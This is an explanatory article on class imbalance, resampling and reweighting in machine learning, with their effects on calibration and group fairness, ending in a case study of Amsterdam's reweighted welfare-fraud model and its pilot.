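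The worst result came from a dataset with only 34 positives among 2,417 records. Discarding negatives raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to having only about 50 training records left, because a random balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample also had a 50% base rate, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or balancing caused the error. Balancing alone could explain it, because a model that learned nothing from balanced data would give everyone a score of about 50% when only 1.4% are positive, an error of about 0.49.

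The prior correction failed when Liu applied it to SMOTE. The calibration error of the boosted trees rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and on Adult it more than doubled. Liu suggests that SMOTE changes what positives look like as well as how common they are. Another possible reason is that the trees had adjusted to only part of the shift, so the full correction overcorrected.

Recalibration on separate records worked better. It fits a curve that converts each score into the share of people with that score who turn out positive. But it also lowered the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, from 0.546 to about 0.51, slightly below the 0.530 of the models trained on the original records. This makes sense if balancing mostly acts by moving the cutoff, because correcting the probabilities makes a 50% cutoff strict again.

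In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, recalibration could not always repair the damage from balancing the classes, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026). The survey also cites a 2026 preprint on more than 1.8 million surgical patients, in which the model trained on the original class proportions was the most useful for decisions.

Intharah and colleagues ran their own comparison of SMOTE against no resampling. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of pairings of dataset and model when they measured the G-mean, which combines the true positive and true negative rates. It did better in only 49.7% when they measured how well the models ranked cases, using the area under the ROC curve. With two strong types of model, choosing a better cutoff without resampling gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE. SMOTE also increased the mean squared error of the probabilities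 in 470 of 636 pairings.

A decision-maker who wants to find more positives can therefore train on the original records and lower the cutoff, as Andersen and colleagues recommend. This keeps the probabilities usable and makes the choice of cutoff explicit. Few researchers seem to compare the options. Of the 110 published applications of resampling that Intharah and colleagues read in full, 9 compared it with class weights or a tuned cutoff and 2 assessed calibration. In surgery, *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) counted 131 studies in which the rarer class made up less than 20% of patients. Of these, 75 made no correction, 45 resampled the data and 11 adjusted the training algorithm, for example with class weights.

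### How rare outcomes affect fairness measures

A rare outcome can also make a fairness measure misleading or unstable. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) studied six measures, each a difference between two groups. They calculated each measure for all 553,270,671 ways to distribute 56 people among the eight combinations of group, true label and decision.

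The chance that the groups had exactly the same selection rate, or exactly the same accuracy, stayed almost constant however rare positives were. Exactly equal true positive rates became more likely as positives became rarer, and exactly equal false positive rates became more likely as negatives became rarer. With only one positive in each group, for example, each true positive rate can only be 0% or 100%, so the two often match by chance. If a group has no positives, its true positive rate is undefined. Precision was the least stable measure, and its differences between groups were no longer symmetrical around zero when the groups differed in size.

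They then trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from Adult, where a prediction of high income is a benefit. As the share of high earners approached 0%, differences in true positive rates between men and women became erratic. At 1%, the test data held only about four high earners, so one person could change the rate for men or women by half. The random forest found only 3% of high earners on average, and a classifier that finds so few has nearly equal true positive rates for men and women.

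The samples had the same base rate for men and women by design, so the experiment shows how rarity affects measurement, but not how balancing affects a base-rate gap. Counting the 553 million cases also treats them all as equally likely, including those in which the classifier is mostly wrong. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the small total of 56 people may exaggerate how often differences are zero or undefined.

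They conclude that selection rates and accuracy are the most reliable measures for imbalanced data. But a measure can be stable without revealing a large inequality. In the clinic example without weights, the groups' selection rates differ by less than 1 percentage point and their accuracy by less than 2, yet a future patient in A is more than twice as likely to get care as one in B.

There is little direct evidence on how oversampling affects fairness. Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature and found five studies that compared disparities between groups with and without oversampling. Four found smaller disparities after oversampling, and one found mixed effects. Intharah and colleagues consider the question unsettled. The answer can depend on whether researchers subtract one group's rate from the other's or divide them, as the clinic example shows.

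### When a network memorizes the rare cases

Large neural networks can fit their training records almost perfectly, so weights may affect them differently. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested class balancing on such networks in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They grouped people by both class and attribute. For example, they divided a set of celebrity photographs into four groups: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among these groups. Accuracy among blond men is the true positive rate for men, so this measure reveals unequal error rates that overall accuracy can hide.

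A prediction of hair colour is neither a benefit nor a burden. In the training photographs, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond. Balancing the classes raises these shares to 65% and 11%, which widens the gap from 22 to 54 percentage points.

LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways of balancing the classes: discarding records from the larger class, drawing records from the smaller class more often, and giving the smaller class more weight. With the last two methods, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on and ended no better than without balancing. This happened on both the celebrity photographs and a collection of online comments, where a positive decision labels a comment toxic and burdens its author.

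LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks memorized the smallest group in the rarer class. Only 1,387 of about 163,000 training photographs show blond men, and balancing either shows each one to the network far more often or gives it far more weight. Stopping training early seemed to reduce the problem. The researchers had deliberately trained for longer than usual, about three times as long on the photographs, so the collapse may be milder in ordinary use.

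Discarding records worked well on the photographs. It kept every blond man and raised their share of the training data from 0.9% to 2.9%. But it lowered worst-group accuracy on a set of bird pictures, where the task is to tell land birds from water birds and a prediction is again neither a benefit nor a burden. Land birds were the larger class, and only 184 of them appeared against water. Discarding records to balance the classes left about 56 of these.

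LaBonte and colleagues got the best results on the bird pictures and the online comments by combining two methods. They first discarded part of the larger class, then drew from the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. They could choose how much to discard without knowing which group each example belonged to, because on all three datasets the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class also had the highest accuracy on its worst group.

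## What does balancing the classes inside each group do?

Balancing the classes inside each group removes the base-rate gap from the training data, so a model that uses group membership no longer requires stronger evidence to select someone from the group with the lower base rate. If the evidence is distributed the same way within each class in both groups, the groups' error rates become equal. Their selection rates move closer together but don't become equal, because the real applicants still have different base rates.

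Class weights that are the same for everyone cannot balance the classes inside both groups when their base rates differ, because they multiply both groups' odds by the same number. Group-wise reweighting instead sets a separate weight for each combination of group and class.

### Weighting every group to the overall base rate

Kamiran and Calders published the best-known version in 2012 under the name "reweighing". AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, includes it, and the city of Amsterdam tried reweighting on a welfare model. Each record gets the weight:

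weight = (group's share × class's share) ÷ share of records in that group and class

The numerator is the share of records expected if group and class were unrelated, and the denominator is the observed share. In the loan example, group A makes up half of the applicants and repayers make up 40%, so the expected share for A's repayers is 20%. Their observed share is 25%, so each gets a weight of 20/25, or 0.8.

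| | Expected share | Observed share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 20% | 25% | 0.80 |
| A, would default | 30% | 25% | 1.20 |
| B, would repay | 20% | 15% | 1.33 |
| B, would default | 30% | 35% | 0.86 |

In the weighted data, 40% of each group repay. The size of each group and the overall base rate stay the same.

As with ordinary class weights, a model trained this way adds a constant to the log-odds, but the constant now differs by group. If P is the overall base rate and p the group's own, then:

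shift in log-odds = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) − ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The weights lower group A's log-odds by 0.41 and raise group B's by 0.44. This exactly cancels the effect of group membership on the model's predictions, so the cutoff on the signal moves from 1.00 for A and 1.42 for B to 1.20 for both, the same cutoff used by a lender who ignores group membership.

Balancing the classes inside each group produces a rule that satisfies equalized odds, and in the loan example no other rule that satisfies equalized odds is more accurate. But balancing only narrows the selection gap from 23.1 points to 13.5.

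This depends on two assumptions. The signal must have the same distribution in both groups among repayers, and also among defaulters. The model must also have group membership as an input, or be able to infer it. If the signal is its only input, the weights have no effect.

### Making every group half positive

Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, go further and balance the classes within each group. Their weight is:

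weight = size of the group ÷ number of its records in that class

Balancing the classes inside each group gives positives and negatives equal total weight in every group. The choice of target base rate matters a lot in the clinic with the rare disease. There, 3% of A and 1% of B will fall ill, and a positive decision is a benefit because it brings follow-up care. Kamiran and Calders's weights bring both groups to the overall base rate of 2%, while FairBalance brings both to 50%.

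| | No weights: A | No weights: B | Kamiran and Calders: A | Kamiran and Calders: B | FairBalance: A | FairBalance: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on the signal | 2.74 | 3.30 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True positive rate (recall) | 23% | 10% | 17% | 17% | 84% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16% | 16% |
| Selection rate (benefit) | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 18% | 17% |
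| Precision | 70% | 67% | 77% | 52% | 14% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% | 97% | 99% | 84% | 84% |

Both schemes satisfy equalized odds. Kamiran and Calders's weights do so partly by reducing the number of future patients found in A from 69 to 52 per 10,000 people, while the number in B rises from 10 to 17. FairBalance finds far more in both groups, 252 in A and 84 in B, but raises more than 1,500 false alarms per 10,000 people in each.

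Unlike common class weights, group-wise weights also make the same score mean different chances of illness in the two groups. With Kamiran and Calders's weights, a score of 50% means a 60% chance of illness in group A and 33% in group B. To get usable probabilities, a clinic has to correct the scores separately for each group.

### Why equal errors need equal weighted base rates

Yu and colleagues derive their scheme from the way logistic regression fits its intercept. At the best fit, the weighted differences between scores and outcomes add up to zero. Yu and colleagues assume that this also holds within each group. Let c₁ be the average score of a group's positives and c₀ the average score of its negatives. The positives' scores fall short of 1 by an average of 1 − c₁, and the negatives' scores exceed 0 by an average of c₀, so:

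total weight of positives × (1 − c₁) = total weight of negatives × c₀

Dividing gives the group's odds in the weighted data:

weighted odds = c₀ ÷ (1 − c₁)

Equalized odds, applied to average scores, requires c₁ and c₀ to be the same in every group. The right side is then the same in every group, so the weighted odds must be too. Equal weighted base rates are therefore necessary, and both schemes produce them.

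The proof has two exceptions that Yu and colleagues do not state. One is a perfect model, which has c₁ = 1 and c₀ = 0 and so satisfies the first equation with any weights. The other is a model that cannot tell the groups apart. Its errors need not cancel within each group, so the lender who ignores group membership achieves equalized odds without weights.

FairBalance also guarantees that the average of the true and false positive rates, measured by scores, is 50% in every group. If positives and negatives have equal total weight in each group, then 1 − c₁ = c₀, so c₁ + c₀ = 1. This does not ensure equalized odds, because positives and negatives could average 80% and 20% in one group but 60% and 40% in a group that is harder to predict.

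### FairBalance on eight datasets

Yu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 30 random splits of each of eight datasets. They always used the favourable outcome, such as a high income or no reoffending, as the positive class. On four datasets they grouped people by two attributes at once, for example sex and race. To calculate the odds gap in the table, they averaged each group's true and false positive rates, then took the largest difference between any two groups.

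| Dataset | Accuracy: no weights | Accuracy: Kamiran and Calders | Accuracy: FairBalance | Odds gap: no weights | Odds gap: Kamiran and Calders | Odds gap: FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 85% | 84% | 81% | 14 points | 8 points | 3 points |
| COMPAS | 67% | 67% | 66% | 31 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| Heart disease | 83% | 84% | 83% | 8 points | 8 points | 7 points |
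| Bank deposits | 90% | 90% | 84% | 9 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| German credit | 76% | 75% | 72% | 29 points | 16 points | 15 points |
| Credit card default | 81% | 81% | 69% | 6 points | 5 points | 13 points |
| Portuguese grades | 92% | 91% | 89% | 5 points | 5 points | 6 points |
| Mathematics grades | 91% | 91% | 91% | 4 points | 3 points | 4 points |

The table supports Kamiran and Calders's weights as a more cautious choice than FairBalance. Yu and colleagues recommend FairBalance, which ranked first on all eight datasets when they measured the odds gap by average scores. But Kamiran and Calders's weights achieved most of the improvement on COMPAS and German credit and never lowered accuracy by more than a point, while FairBalance lowered it by up to 12 points. FairBalance's models ranked people about as well as the unweighted ones, so the accuracy loss came from where the 50%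 cutoff fell, as with any class balancing.

On the credit card data, FairBalance reduced the gap between groups in average scores from 8 points to 1 but more than doubled the gap in decisions. The unweighted model probably predicted repayment for nearly everyone, so its decisions could differ only slightly between groups. Balancing moves the cutoff into the middle of the scores, where a small difference between groups changes many decisions.

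The guarantee held only approximately on Adult, COMPAS and German credit, even in the training data. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because the two attributes in each dataset are correlated. The model's form could also explain it. A logistic regression with one coefficient for sex and one for race has no separate coefficient for each combination of the two, so its errors may not cancel out among, say, non-white women.

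They also tested methods that delete or add records instead of weighting them. One deleted every record whose prediction changed when they switched the person's sex or race. On COMPAS, it left the gap in average scores at 15 points, while FairBalance cut it to 2. Deleting such records does not equalize the groups' base rates. Another method created artificial records until every combination of group and class had the same size. It worked about as well as FairBalance but took ten minutes on the credit card data, while FairBalance took less than a second.

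### When the evidence differs between groups

Weights cannot equalize errors if the features are more informative about one group than the other, so Zhao and colleagues also change the features. They use adversarial debiasing with two adversaries, one trained only on positives and the other only on negatives. If neither can predict which group a person belongs to, the features have the same distribution for positives in both groups, and the same is true for negatives. Any classifier that uses those features then satisfies equalized odds. The method produces the condition that the loan and clinic examples assume, and it does not need anyone's group after training.

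The classifier itself trains on the balanced error rate, which in practice means ordinary class weights, the same for both groups. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that shows what each part contributes:

accuracy gap ≤ 2 × base-rate gap × balanced error rate + 2 × error-rate gap

The error-rate gap is again the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. Aligning the features within each class reduces this gap, and training on the balanced error rate reduces the first term. (Zhao and colleagues define the balanced error rate as a sum instead of an average, so their formula lacks the first factor of 2.) The bound is loose. At a common cutoff of 1.20, the lender's error-rate gap is zero and its balanced error rate is 16.4%, so the accuracy gap could be as large as 6.5 points, but it is 2 points.

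The experiments separate the effect of the balanced loss from that of the two adversaries. On Adult, where a prediction of high income is a benefit, a version with the same adversaries but an ordinary loss brought men's and women's error rates close together, but accuracy still differed by about 12 points between them. The full method's near-equal accuracy on Adult therefore came from the balanced loss. On COMPAS, where a positive prediction is a burden, 47% of defendants reoffended, so the classes were already nearly balanced and balancing them changed little. There the full method lost less accuracy than the other fair methods.

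### Who pays for the narrower gap

In the clinic, Kamiran and Calders's weights made group A worse off. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured how often and how severely this happens. They had medical uses in mind, where a positive prediction is a benefit because it leads to care. They focused on the miss rate, the share of actual positives a model fails to flag.

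They simulated 10,000 people at a time, using 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the population. The event affected 10% of group B and either 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A. Combining the two group sizes with the three rates gave six conditions. Three other features, distributed alike in both groups, also influenced the outcome. They repeated each condition 3,000 times with six classifiers: two kinds of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. They trained each classifier on the same data with and without the weights.

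When the groups had equal base rates, the weights had almost no effect. In the other four conditions, they lowered the miss rate for the group with the lower base rate and raised it for the group with the higher base rate. The table gives the results for ordinary logistic regression.

| Group with the higher base rate | Its share of people | Base rates, this group and the other | Shift in log-odds | Rise in its miss rate | Extra misses per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowing due to this rise |
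|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 13.5% and 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| A | 50% | 13.5% and 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 | 42% |
| B | 50% | 10% and 7% | −0.18 | 5.3 points | 53 | 42% |
| B | 80% | 10% and 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

The minority with the higher base rate fared worst. Its miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, and the share of its members the model flagged fell from 12.6% to 11.1%. The difference between the two groups' miss rates shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but nearly three-quarters of that change came from missing more people in the minority.

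Small groups shift most because the overall base rate is an average in which large groups count for more. It lies close to the majority's base rate and far from the minority's:

distance from a group's base rate to the overall rate = base-rate gap × other group's share

With a gap of 3.5 points, a group that makes up 20% of the population is 2.8 points from the overall rate, while the other group is only 0.7 points away. Likewise, if A made up a fifth of the clinic's patients instead of half, the overall rate would be 1.4%, and the weights would give both groups a recall of 13%, down from 23% for A and up from 10% for B.

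The two equal-sized cases have similar shifts, but group B's miss rate rose more than group A's. Ionescu and colleagues explain that more of B's positives had scores close to the cutoff, so a similar shift pushed more of them below it.

The pattern held for all six classifiers. The minority's miss rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points, with the smallest rise under gradient boosting. The harm was clearest with the decision tree, where the two groups' miss rates were within 0.3 points of each other before weighting. After weighting, the minority's was 4.3 points higher. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every case, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

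The 74% figure compares rates, but the total number of people missed hardly changed. In a population of 10,000 with 2,000 people in the minority, the weights caused about 16 extra misses in the minority and prevented about 17 in the majority. Because the minority is smaller, the risk of being missed rose more for each of its members than it fell for each member of the majority.

Ionescu and colleagues suggest separate cutoffs that equalize miss rates directly, though they did not test them. Weights could also spare the minority if the designer chose a different target base rate. The argument behind FairBalance requires only that all groups have the same weighted base rate, whatever it is. The clinic could leave A's weights alone and count B's future patients about three times as heavily as B's healthy people, which brings B to A's 3%. Both groups would then have a cutoff of 2.74 and a recall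 of 23%. The clinic would find 23 future patients per 10,000 people in B instead of 10, with about 26 more false alarms, and nobody in A would lose care.

### Which weights cost the least accuracy

Equal weighted base rates narrow the selection gap but don't close it. A lender that wants statistical parity has to overshoot. Zeng and colleagues work out by how much, starting from the most accurate cutoff on the probability of repayment that each group would have under the chosen fairness condition. They then change the training data so that an ordinary model with a cutoff of 50% makes the same decisions:

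multiply the group's positives by (1 − cutoff)

multiply the group's negatives by cutoff

In the loan example, parity requires cutoffs of 72.9% for A and 27.1% for B. The lender therefore weights A's repayers by 0.271 and A's defaulters by 0.729, and swaps these weights for B. This reverses the base-rate gap, so B has the higher repayment rate in the reweighted data.

| Training data | Base rate in training, A and B | Approved, A and B | Selection gap | Overall accuracy |
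|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 50% and 30% | 50.0% and 26.9% | 23.1 points | 85.1% |
| Kamiran and Calders | 40% and 40% | 45.1% and 31.6% | 13.5 points | 84.6% |
| FairBalance | 50% and 50% | 50.0% and 36.3% | 13.7 points | 84.1% |
| Most accurate under parity | 27% and 54% | 38.1% and 38.1% | 0 points | 82.4% |

FairBalance leaves a slightly wider gap than Kamiran and Calders's weights and is half a point less accurate, so in this example it is the worse choice for anyone who cares only about selection rates and overall accuracy. Its advantage is equal accuracy in both groups.

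The lender can get the same result by changing the penalty for each mistake during training instead of adding or removing records. Under parity, the penalty in A is 0.729 for wrongly approving someone and 0.271 for wrongly refusing them, and in B the penalties are reversed. Zeng and colleagues prove that both methods yield the most accurate classifier for the chosen selection gap, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

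A real lender does not know the right cutoffs in advance. Zeng and colleagues find them by repeatedly halving the search range. At each step, they train a model, measure its selection gap on the original records, and strengthen or weaken the weights, until the gap reaches the target. For neural networks, they save time by adjusting the weights 15 times during a single training run.

On synthetic data, where a positive decision was neither a benefit nor a burden, the best possible accuracy under exact parity was 72.7%. Both methods reached 72.2% with an average gap of 1.3 points. On real data with a target of zero, resampling left an average gap of 0.8 points on Adult and 0.7 on law school admissions, two datasets where a positive prediction is a benefit. The average gap was 3.0 points on COMPAS, where a positive prediction is a burden.

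They also compared their resampling with FAWOS, a method that only adds artificial positives to the disadvantaged group. At its standard setting, FAWOS raises that group's odds to match the other group's, much as the clinic could do for B. This protects members of the better-off group by leaving their data untouched, but FAWOS lost more accuracy than their resampling at every selection gap.

### When the outcome does not shape the evidence

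In the loan and clinic examples, the outcome produces the evidence. Future patients show one kind of signal and healthy people another, whatever their group. In other cases the evidence helps to cause the outcome, as when a higher income makes repayment more likely. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same weights can have different effects in such cases.

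Suppose a lender knows only each applicant's income and group, and half of each group has a high income. In group A, 70% of high earners and 30% of low earners repay. In group B, 45% of high earners and 15% of low earners do. The base rates are again 50% for A and 30% for B, and the benefit is getting a loan. Kamiran and Calders's weights count B's repayers more heavily, and most of those repayers are high earners. As a result, 54% of B but only 46% of A have high incomes in the weighted data. The weights have removed the link between group and repayment, but they have also created a link between group and income that is absent among the real applicants.

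The lender now approves every high earner and refuses every low earner in both groups. It approves 50% of each group, so statistical parity holds. Equalized odds fails because the lender approves 70% of A's repayers but 75% of B's, and 30% of A's defaulters but 39% of B's. In the original loan example, the same weights gave equal error rates but unequal selection rates.

The simulations by Ionescu and colleagues are also of this kind, which explains why the weights only about halved the selection gap there. Among people with the same features, belonging to group A changed the log-odds of the event by 0.7. The base rates of 13.5% and 10% differ by only 0.34 in log-odds, and the weights remove only that difference. Ionescu and colleagues describe reweighting as a way to enforce statistical parity, but in their results it came closer to equalizing miss rates.

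Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing works as intended under two conditions. First, among people with the same outcome, the useful features must be unrelated to group. Second, once the group is known, the other features that reflect it must give no information about the outcome or the useful features. The model is then as accurate as possible without relying on group, and its accuracy stays the same if the link between group and outcome changes.

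In each of the four cases they tested, the prediction was neither a benefit nor a burden. In three of them, a network had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. The colour of the noise at the top of each picture served as the group and strongly predicted the digit class. They balanced colour and digit class in the training data and tested on pictures in which the two were unrelated. For worst-group accuracy, each combination of colour and class counts as a group.

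| Digit pictures | Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour separate from the digit | Original | 72% | 38% |
| Colour separate from the digit | Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| A green cross also hints at the answer | Balanced | 65% | 56% |
| The digit itself affects the colour | Balanced | 67% | 0% |

Balancing worked when both conditions held. It failed when the pictures contained a green cross whose position was linked to both colour and class, because balancing by colour left the cross's position as a clue to the class. It failed completely for one combination when the noise colour depended partly on the digit.

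In the fourth case, the text of a product review helps to determine whether readers find it useful. Schrouff and colleagues added letters to common words to mark two artificial groups of reviews. Balancing the classes inside each group reduced the difference in error rates between the groups from 54 percentage points to 6, but accuracy was 57%, compared with 66% for a model trained on data balanced only by class. That comparison makes balancing inside groups look worse than it should, because the 66% comes from reviews in which the added letters helped to predict the answer. On reviews where the letters did not help, the model trained with balancing inside groups was slightly more accurate, at 58% against 56%.

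Schrouff and colleagues found stronger evidence against balancing in a further test on the same reviews. They added a penalty for differences in the model's scores between groups, and it worked better on the original data than on the balanced data. Balancing had linked the useful parts of the text to the group, as it linked income to group for the lender, so the penalty suppressed information the model needed.

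Designers seldom know the causal structure of their data, but they can check for remaining problems after balancing. Schrouff and colleagues did this with photographs of celebrities, predicting blond hair, which is neither a benefit nor a burden. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. A network pretrained on other images reached 73% for the worst group, but the gap in error rates hardly narrowed, which suggested that poor features were not the main cause. They then trained on the original photographs with a penalty for unequal errors. The gap in error rates almost vanished, but worst-group accuracy fell to 15%. They conclude that another attribute, linked to both hair colour and gender, was probably influencing the predictions, and that balancing by gender alone could not remove its influence.

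## What happened when Amsterdam reweighted its welfare model?

In tests, the weights nearly removed the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. In a live pilot in 2023, a gap by nationality appeared in the opposite direction, and the city stopped the project.

Amsterdam began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. A positive decision burdens applicants, because investigators can demand bank statements, summon them or visit their homes, and payments may arrive late. Privacy law kept the city from sharing the real records, so Lighthouse Reports, which published *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, wrote tests that city officials ran on them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) carries the accompanying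 article from MIT Technology Review.

### The model and its label

Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out nationality, gender and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The positive class was "investigation worthy", which is broader than fraud and depends on the judgement of city staff. The city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation.

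Smart Check was trained on records of 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled positive. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, and an advisory council that included benefit recipients put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. The model would have to assess every applicant, but its training data covered only people who had already been investigated.

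### What the first model's figures imply

Lighthouse Reports published the first four rows of this table for the original model, and the other three follow from them.

| First model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
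| Implied base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Implied true positive rate | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Implied accuracy | 58.0% | 60.2% |

The base rates come from two ways of counting the same wrongful flags. Dividing the share of the whole group by the false positive rate gives the share of the group that did not merit investigation:

non-Dutch: 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40.3%, so the base rate is 59.7%

Dutch: 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53.0%, so the base rate is 47.0%

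By three of the four published measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. By the fourth, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because their flags were more often wrong. The base-rate gap of nearly 13 points accounts for this disagreement, as a similar gap did in the COMPAS dispute. Multiplying each group's prior odds by TPR ÷ FPR gives the odds that a flag is right:

non-Dutch: 1.48 × 1.35 = 2.00, so 67% of flags are right

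Dutch: 0.89 × 1.72 = 1.52, so 60% of flags are right

A flag was weaker evidence against a non-Dutch applicant than against a Dutch one, but it was right more often because the non-Dutch group had a higher base rate. If both groups had had a base rate of 47% and their error rates had stayed the same, about 46% of non-Dutch flags would have been wrong, compared with 40% of Dutch flags. The same group would then have fared better on all four measures.

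The difference in base rates does not explain the size of the 18-point gap in flags. The model was a weak predictor, with true positive rates only 15 to 19 points above its false positive rates. If it had been about this weak but had the same error rates for both groups, the 13-point difference in base rates would have produced a gap in flags of only about 2 points. For non-Dutch applicants, the model was slightly less accurate than flagging everyone, which would have been right 59.7% of the time.

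Lighthouse Reports obtained results for three datasets: the past investigations, a trial on newer applications and the later pilot. It does not say which dataset these percentages describe. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.29 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, which matches the 30% difference it reports for the trial. But the base rates look like those of the past investigations. The percentages also imply that about a quarter of each group merited investigation but went unflagged, and caseworkers who normally flag 7% of people are unlikely to have found that many among ordinary applications.

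The figures therefore most likely describe the past investigations. If so, 60% and 47% are the base rates among people the city had already chosen to investigate, and are weak evidence about non-Dutch and Dutch applicants in general.

### The measure the city chose

The city decided to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that investigating people without cause harms them, and that every group should bear this burden equally. It also considered equalizing the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, but rejected that measure as too narrowly about the model's efficiency.

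The chosen measure is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate. The city only has to check the flagged applications and count everyone in the group, without finding out which unflagged applications deserved a closer look. In the trial, which covered applications from April 2021 to March 2022, experts re-examined only the flagged applications, and their findings had no consequences for the applicants.

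However, the measure depends on the base rate:

share of the group wrongly flagged = (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of all the people in each group, in data with the base rates above. It would be fair by the city's measure, but among people who did not merit investigation, it would flag 37% of the non-Dutch and 28% of the Dutch.

### What the weights changed

In the trial, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center article, it was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city compared these results with its caseworkers' decisions and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

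The city then changed the training weights by nationality and label together:

| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation worthy | More weight | Less weight |
| Not investigation worthy | Less weight | More weight |

Kamiran and Calders's weights follow the same pattern when the non-Western group has the higher recorded base rate. In the medical simulations of Ionescu and colleagues, such weights disadvantaged the group with the higher base rate. In Amsterdam, a missed case spares the applicant an investigation, so the weights instead disadvantage Western applicants if they receive more flags.

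Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so the weights could act only through features associated with it. In tests before the pilot, reweighting still made the shares of wrongful flags almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city had not tried to correct the difference between men and women, and it persisted. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the weights widened that difference. A spokesperson later said the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

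The difference between the two groups in how often flags were wrong also grew substantially, as one would expect. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often than flags on Dutch applicants. Raising the bar for non-Dutch applicants removes their weakest cases, so their remaining flags are right even more often, while lowering it for Dutch applicants adds weak cases, so their flags are wrong more often.

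Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it describes this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility results rule out exact equality on every measure, but a model can still improve on several at once. For instance, reducing wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants also tends to bring the groups' overall flag rates closer together.

### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, while the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam gives an April start. This time, staff checked each flagged application, and if they agreed with the flag, an investigation followed.

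The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both differences were the reverse of the first model's. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the share that were warranted was almost the same as for caseworkers.

The city gives a more favourable account. According to its project page, the model seemed to perform better than the old method in a final evaluation and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may use different comparisons. The model took over the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not definitely rule out discrimination, which fits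 an inconclusive analysis better than a proven reversal.

### Why did the direction change?

Unlike the training data, the pilot included applicants whom no caseworker would have found suspicious. A lower base rate alone cannot explain the reversal. The model that wrongly flags 15% of each group has false positive rates of 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch applicants. If only 7% of each group merited investigation and those rates stayed the same, it would wrongly flag about 35% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch applicants, a bias in the original direction. The false positive rates must therefore have changed for the bias to reverse.

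They could have changed because the weights relied on stand-ins for nationality. Suppose that, among people under investigation, one nationality group was more likely to have received benefits before. The weights would have changed how much that history counted. If the association was weaker or reversed among ordinary applicants, the same correction could have failed or gone too far. This would explain what happened, but nobody has published the comparison of features that could confirm it.

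A similar problem arose in what appears to be a different city model. *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, from openresearch.amsterdam, reports that mixing old and new cases before splitting the data cut a measure of unequal false positive rates from 0.40 to 0.16, while the model performed as well as before. Measured bias can thus depend heavily on which cases are in the test data.

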